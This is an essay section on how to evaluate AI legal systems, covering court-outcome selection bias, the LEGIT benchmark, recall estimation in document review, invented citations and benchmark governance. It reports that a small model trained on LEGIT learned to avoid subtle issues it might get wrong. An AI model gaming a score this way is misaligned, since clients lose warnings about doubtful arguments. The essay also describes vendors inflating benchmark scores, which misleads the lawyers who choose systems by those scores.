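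A firm choosing a system will find its best test tasks in its own past files. They come from its own clients and are as messy as its usual work, and the firm can test systems under the same confidentiality terms it uses for client work. It should draw matters at random rather than pick memorable ones, and remove later documents that give away the answer, such as a settlement letter. Forty matters are too few to measure a pass rate precisely, but comparing two systems on the same matters can still be useful. If only system A does acceptable work on 12 of the matters and only system B does on three, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time if the systems were equally good.

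Past files can't cover work the firm has never done. If the firm has handled 40 sales of software companies and takes on its first sale of a hospital, its lawyers have to judge which of the old problems will come up again.

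## Court outcomes, document review and other evidence from practice

A firm's past files also show how its matters ended, such as whether a court accepted a brief or a buyer recovered its losses. These outcomes are an imperfect standard, because they depend on much besides the quality of the work and most legal work never leads to a clear one. They are still an appealing alternative to graders' opinions, because clients care about results and a result might supply the ground truth that experts can't agree on.

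### Winning as a measure of a brief

A motion for summary judgment asks a judge to decide a case without a trial because the important facts aren't in dispute. In *Does Lawyering Matter*, Tippett, Alexander and colleagues (2022) used the briefs in 444 federal employment cases to predict who would win such motions. Employers filed nearly all the motions, and judges granted 76% of them.

Tippett and colleagues scored their predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on which side had filed the motion scored 0.481 and were right about 74% of the time. Their best citation model, which used the success of other briefs citing the same cases, scored 0.477. They describe this model as having no information about which side wrote a brief, but one of its inputs is the success rate of related briefs from the same side, which largely reveals the side.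 When they analysed each side separately, the scores fell below 0.2.

Even that remainder may not reflect skill. One of the most predictive citations was *Hawkins v. PepsiCo*, in which an appeals court held that a personality conflict can be a legitimate reason to fire someone. An employer's lawyer may cite it after careful research, or because the client's facts happen to resemble those in the case. Tippett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the lawyer's skill from the merits of the case using the text of a brief. A company that sold an AI system to employers could truthfully report that the system won three quarters of its motions, but readers would learn almost nothing from that figure about the quality of the briefs.

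Yang and colleagues decided against testing graders by asking them which of two briefs came from the winning side, because a lawyer who guessed well might only have recognised the stronger case.

Good advocacy seems to make some difference. *Does Quality Matter* reports that US Supreme Court decisions are associated with the quality of the oral argument, even after controlling for the quality of the brief. But small effects are hard to detect from wins and losses. Suppose a better brief raises an employee's chance of defeating the employer's motion from 24% to 29%. An evaluator would need about 1,200 randomly assigned cases with each kind of brief to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would be cheaper to give retired judges the same invented case, some with the AI system's brief and some with a lawyer's. This would hold the facts constant, but the evaluator would again be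 relying on a panel of graders.

### Which disputes reach a judgment

Courts decide only some disputes, and those are not a random sample. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, gave the classic explanation, which Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, restate and test against later evidence. In the model, the two sides go to trial if

plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > (cost of trial − cost of settling) / amount at stake

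Both estimates are of the plaintiff's chance of winning, and the costs are the two sides' combined. Suppose the buyer in the $50 million sale claims $5 million from the seller, and each side would spend $500,000 on a trial and nothing on a settlement. They go to trial only if their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points.

In a close case, the buyer might put its chance of winning at 50% and the seller might put the buyer's chance at 16%. The buyer then expects to gain $2.0 million from a trial after costs, and the seller expects to lose $1.3 million, so no settlement would leave both better off. In a clear case, an equally large disagreement about the facts might produce estimates of 99.9% and 98%. The buyer then expects to gain $4.5 million and the seller expects to lose $5.4 million, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off.

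This selection can distort a benchmark built from decided cases. Suppose that 1,000 disputes include 800 clear ones, with the buyer in the right in 700, and 200 close ones, of which the buyer would win half. Suppose also that half of the close disputes go to trial, but only 5% of the clear ones do.

| | All disputes | Tried cases |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 140 |
| Share that are close | 20% | 71% |
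| Share the buyer wins | 80% | 61% |
| Accuracy of a system that gets clear cases right and guesses on close ones | 90% | 64% |

A firm that wanted advice on everyday disputes would underestimate this system if it looked only at tried cases.

Settlement can distort the sample of tried cases in either direction. Klerman and Lee describe a study by Studdert and Mello in which experts reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims, including those that had settled. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't, so tried cases contained too many weak claims. Klerman found the opposite in private criminal prosecutions from thirteenth-century England. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had already settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the litigated cases and 37% in the settled ones. Helland,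 Klerman and Lee found hardly any selection bias in New York cases where lawyers worked for a share of the award.

Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials. This prediction has only modest support, and in other models the better-informed side wins more often. An evaluator therefore can't correct for selection with a standard formula and needs some information about the cases that settled.

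### Judgments as an answer key

A court's judgment gives the result and explains how the court decided each issue. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) uses these explanations to build LEGIT, a benchmark of 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. A language model turns each judgment into a tree. The plaintiff's claim and the court's final order are at the top, and the parties' arguments and the court's conclusions on each issue are below.

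In one case, a dead man's family sued an insurer. The policy covered only sudden, fortuitous and external accidents, so each of those conditions became an issue. Whether the death was external depended on whether the man had choked or had died from an existing illness.

The system under test receives the facts and the claim, and has to predict the order and explain its reasoning. Its score out of 10 is

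5 (if the order is right) + 2 × share of issues covered + 3 × share of issues covered and decided correctly

Suppose a case has six issues, and a system covers four of them and decides three as the court did. It scores 7.8 if it also predicts the order correctly and 2.8 if it doesn't.

Two groups of Korean lawyers marked the same 44 answers, and their scores agreed far more closely than those in most studies of legal grading (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87). But the lawyers only had to judge whether an answer covered an issue and matched the court's conclusion, not whether the court was right.

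LEGIT treats the court's view as correct on every issue, although the judgments come from district courts and a higher court might reverse them. It also assumes that the judgment lists every issue worth raising, so a system gets no credit for a good argument that neither party made or that the court didn't need to address.

The facts may also make the task easier than giving real advice. Lee and colleagues had a model extract them from the whole judgment, including the court's reasoning. Tippett and colleagues report that critics of earlier tests of this kind say judges select and word the facts to fit their decision. A lawyer advising a client before trial has to work from conflicting accounts instead.

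Lee and colleagues left out criminal cases and any judgment containing phrases such as "compensation for damages" or "negligence rate", to avoid cases that depend on a judge's discretion. These exclusions make the answer key more reliable, but they would probably rule out a claim like the buyer's. They also did not score citations. At least 25 Supreme Court decisions in their data support the same rule about debtors who give away property, and each judgment cites only one or two of them, so scoring citations against the judgment would have penalised equally good authorities.

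When Lee and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its LEGIT score, it decided more issues correctly but covered fewer issues overall. They suggest it learned to avoid subtle issues it might get wrong. A lawyer who did this would serve clients badly, because a client needs to hear about a doubtful argument before the other side raises it.

### Contracts that never reach a court

Contract work provides even fewer court outcomes than litigation. Suppose a system drafts indemnity clauses for 1,000 company sales, and 3% of them lead to a claim within three years. If two thirds of those 30 claims settle, at most ten reach a judge, and by then the firm will have replaced the system several times. The law can take even longer to become clear, as it has in Delaware on claims by buyers who knew a seller's statement was false.

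The absence of a dispute isn't good evidence either, because the clause may have been well drafted or the seller's statements may have been true.

Guha, Zhang and colleagues note in *There is no free benchmark* that no universally accepted measure exists of what makes a contract good. An evaluator could score a negotiation by the monetary value it secures for the client. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the seller's statement about its customers is false, which would cost the buyer $6 million. A $5 million cap on the seller's liability is then worth $500,000 to the buyer on average, and a $500,000 cap is worth $50,000. A negotiator who accepts the lower cap for a $600,000 price cut does $150,000 better than one who secures the higher cap at the full price.

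If the chance of a false statement is 20%, the higher cap is worth $900,000 more than the lower one, and the first negotiator does worse. Nobody knows the true probability in a real sale, but an evaluator who invents the sale can set it and tell both negotiators, which makes the score definite. The test then leaves out estimating the risk, which is an important part of the work.

### Checking a million documents

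Document review is one litigation task in which lawyers regularly measure a machine's work without an agreed answer key. Each side in a US lawsuit must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, and a large company may have millions to search. In technology-assisted review, a person labels a small number of documents as relevant or not, and software uses those labels to classify the rest.

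Recall is the share of relevant documents that a review finds, and precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. A party needs high recall because federal rules treat an incomplete answer as a failure to answer, but the same rules limit the party's burden to what is proportionate to the case.

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, compared technology-assisted review with manual review. They used data from the 2009 Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests sponsored by the US standards agency NIST. The official reviewers were law students and lawyers from document-review companies. Two teams that used technology-assisted review did better than these reviewers would have done by reading the whole collection. One of the teams came from the University of Waterloo,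 where Cormack was a professor, so the comparison wasn't fully independent.

According to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, the software and the human reviewers had similar recall, but the software had far higher precision. The reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. Only 4% of the missed documents were of arguable relevance, so most of the disagreement came from avoidable mistakes.

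Document reviewers often disagree. Grossman and Cormack cite work by Ellen Voorhees on an earlier, general search task at TREC, in which three sets of reviewers judged 13,435 documents. Overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does, ranged from 42% to 49%. If two reviewers each pick 100 documents, an overlap of 43% means they have only 60 in common.

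Voorhees concluded that a search system could in practice reach no more than about 65% recall at 65% precision, because people agreed with one another only that much. That limit is too strict if the system is compared with a panel whose random mistakes cancel out, but disagreement still limits what anyone can measure. The e-discovery company CloudNine quotes the 2011 TREC report as finding that several teams' recall was already about as high as the evaluation methods of the time could reasonably measure.

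Courts have accepted this uncertainty. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved the use of technology-assisted review. The software doesn't have to be perfect, because the opinion's goal, as quoted in Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations*, is a method that has higher recall and precision than the alternative without costing more than the case justifies.

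Lawyers still disagree about whether attorneys should screen the documents that software selects. Keeling and colleagues reported in 2020 that attorney review significantly improved the quality of a production, the set of documents a party hands over. Grossman and Cormack (2021) replied that the article contained a material error, and that screening by people raises precision but lowers recall. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues denied the error in *Humans Against the Machines*. If screening does have that effect, the choice depends partly on whether a party worries more about withholding a relevant document or handing over a confidential one.

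### One sample and three reviewers

Suppose software searches one million documents and selects 100,000, of which lawyers find 70,000 relevant. Precision is 70%. To estimate recall, the lawyers also need to know how many relevant documents are among the 900,000 that the software left out. They read a random sample of 1,500 and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%, which suggests that the software missed about 9,000. So

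recall ≈ 70,000 / (70,000 + 9,000) ≈ 89%

With only 15 relevant documents in the sample, the number missed could plausibly be from 5,500 to 14,800, which puts recall between about 83% and 93%. A sample of 6,000 would roughly halve that range.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that a different reviewer might judge relevance differently. The table shows the results when three reviewers judge the same documents.

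| Reviewer | Relevant among the 100,000 selected | Relevant in the sample of 1,500 | Estimated number missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 63,000 | 5 | 3,000 | 95% |
| Original | 70,000 | 15 | 9,000 | 89% |
| More lenient | 75,000 | 30 | 18,000 | 81% |

The stricter and the more lenient reviewer both produce recall estimates outside the original interval. The relevant documents that software misses are likely to be borderline, so a strict reviewer tends to reject a larger share of them than of the documents it finds, which makes the search look more complete. If the reviewer were 10% stricter about every kind of document, recall would not change.

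This gives the party that runs the search a reason to be strict when it checks the sample. The two sides can reduce the problem by mixing selected and unselected documents so the reviewer can't tell them apart, and by letting opposing lawyers read part of the sample. They should also examine the content of the missed documents, because recall counts a decisive email and a routine calendar entry equally.

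A buyer's lawyers could use the same check before an acquisition. Suppose a system reads 600 contracts and flags 60 as needing someone's consent. The lawyers read 100 of the other 540 and find no more. As many as 14 of the 540 could still need consent. If missing one could lose the buyer a major customer, the lawyers should read more. The check works because the same yes-or-no question applies to hundreds of contracts, so it can't be used on a single memo about how to structure the deal.

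### Records of invented citations

Some evidence from practice comes from mistakes that courts discover. Researchers keep public databases of cases in which someone relied on citations or law that an AI system made up. Guha and colleagues, writing mostly in 2025, refer to more than 120 documented cases.

A count like this shows that the problem is real and that lawyers' checks sometimes fail. It can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many court papers lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The 120 cases would be 1.2% of 10,000 such papers, but only 0.012% of a million. The count also omits invented citations that nobody noticed. It can rise even as the systems improve, if more people use them or judges check more carefully. It also provides little evidence about subtler failures, such as citing a real case for a point it doesn't support.

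Researchers could check every citation in a random sample of court filings to estimate how often filings contain citation errors. They would still have to find out which filings involved AI.

Even in a controlled test, the error rate depends on the questions asked. Guha and colleagues recount that academics found hallucinations in the answers to 33% of their queries to a Thomson Reuters research tool, which the company had promoted as avoiding hallucinations. Thomson Reuters responded in 2024 that its own tests showed an error rate of about 10%. Different questions may explain the gap, but outsiders can't check because the company didn't publish the ones it used.

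### Who sets the standard

Every method so far requires choices, and Guha and colleagues examine how those choices can favour the people who make them. A benchmark's builder decides which tasks and examples to include, which systems to test, how to run them, what to measure and how much to publish.

A company can advertise a high score on an easy test. Paxton AI announced more than 94% accuracy on what it called the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to recognise whether one case had explicitly overruled another, which simple word-counting programs can do almost perfectly. A company can also raise its score by changing how it runs a test. Google reported that its Gemini model had beaten GPT-4 on a widely used set of questions, but the lead came from an unusual way of prompting and disappeared under standard conditions.

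Companies can also raise a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, let a few favoured companies do this privately. If a company tested ten equally good versions, and each score had an independent standard error of about four points, like that of the leader on Harvey's LAB, the best score would on average be about six points too high.

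Guha and colleagues conclude that none of the obvious candidates to run a public benchmark has the right mix of money, skill and incentives:

| Who runs it | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Money and technical skill | They gain from tests that suit their own systems |
| Law firms | They know how lawyers use the tools | They compete, so they prefer to keep results private |
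| Academics | Independence and rigorous methods | They lack money and access to many commercial systems |
| Public bodies | A duty to serve the public | They lack technical expertise |

Journals usually expect academics to publish their data, but developers can then train on it. Academics also get little credit for rerunning an old benchmark on new systems, whereas building a new one gets them a publication.

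Guha and colleagues suggest different arrangements for different budgets. With a large budget, an independent organisation could run the whole evaluation itself, as NIST has done for face recognition since 1994. NIST tests the systems that companies submit on private data, which makes the test hard to game. With a medium budget, a consortium could share the work, with public bodies choosing the tasks, academics designing the procedures, and law firms supplying money and expert graders. Large firms might, however, steer the consortium towards their own kind of work and demand to see the results first. With a small budget, a funder could pay for a few narrow tests. Guha and colleagues would start with tools for people who can't afford a lawyer, because those users are the least able to test a system themselves and may be badly harmed by wrong advice.

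Their article states that, apart from document review, no public benchmark covered large parts of legal practice such as drafting briefs or revising contracts. Harvey has since filled some of that gap with LAB. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis run the systems and publish the scores. This divides some of the decisions among the three companies, as a consortium would, although Harvey still has the most influence over what counts as good work.

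An independent organisation would also have to choose its experts, and a panel of lawyers who usually act for buyers may favour aggressive indemnity clauses without meaning to. In document review, the people who agree on the check have opposite interests. A benchmark for deal work could do the same by asking both lawyers who usually act for buyers and lawyers who usually act for sellers to review every criterion. If both groups accept a criterion, it can count towards the main score. If only one does, the evaluator can report it separately as contested.
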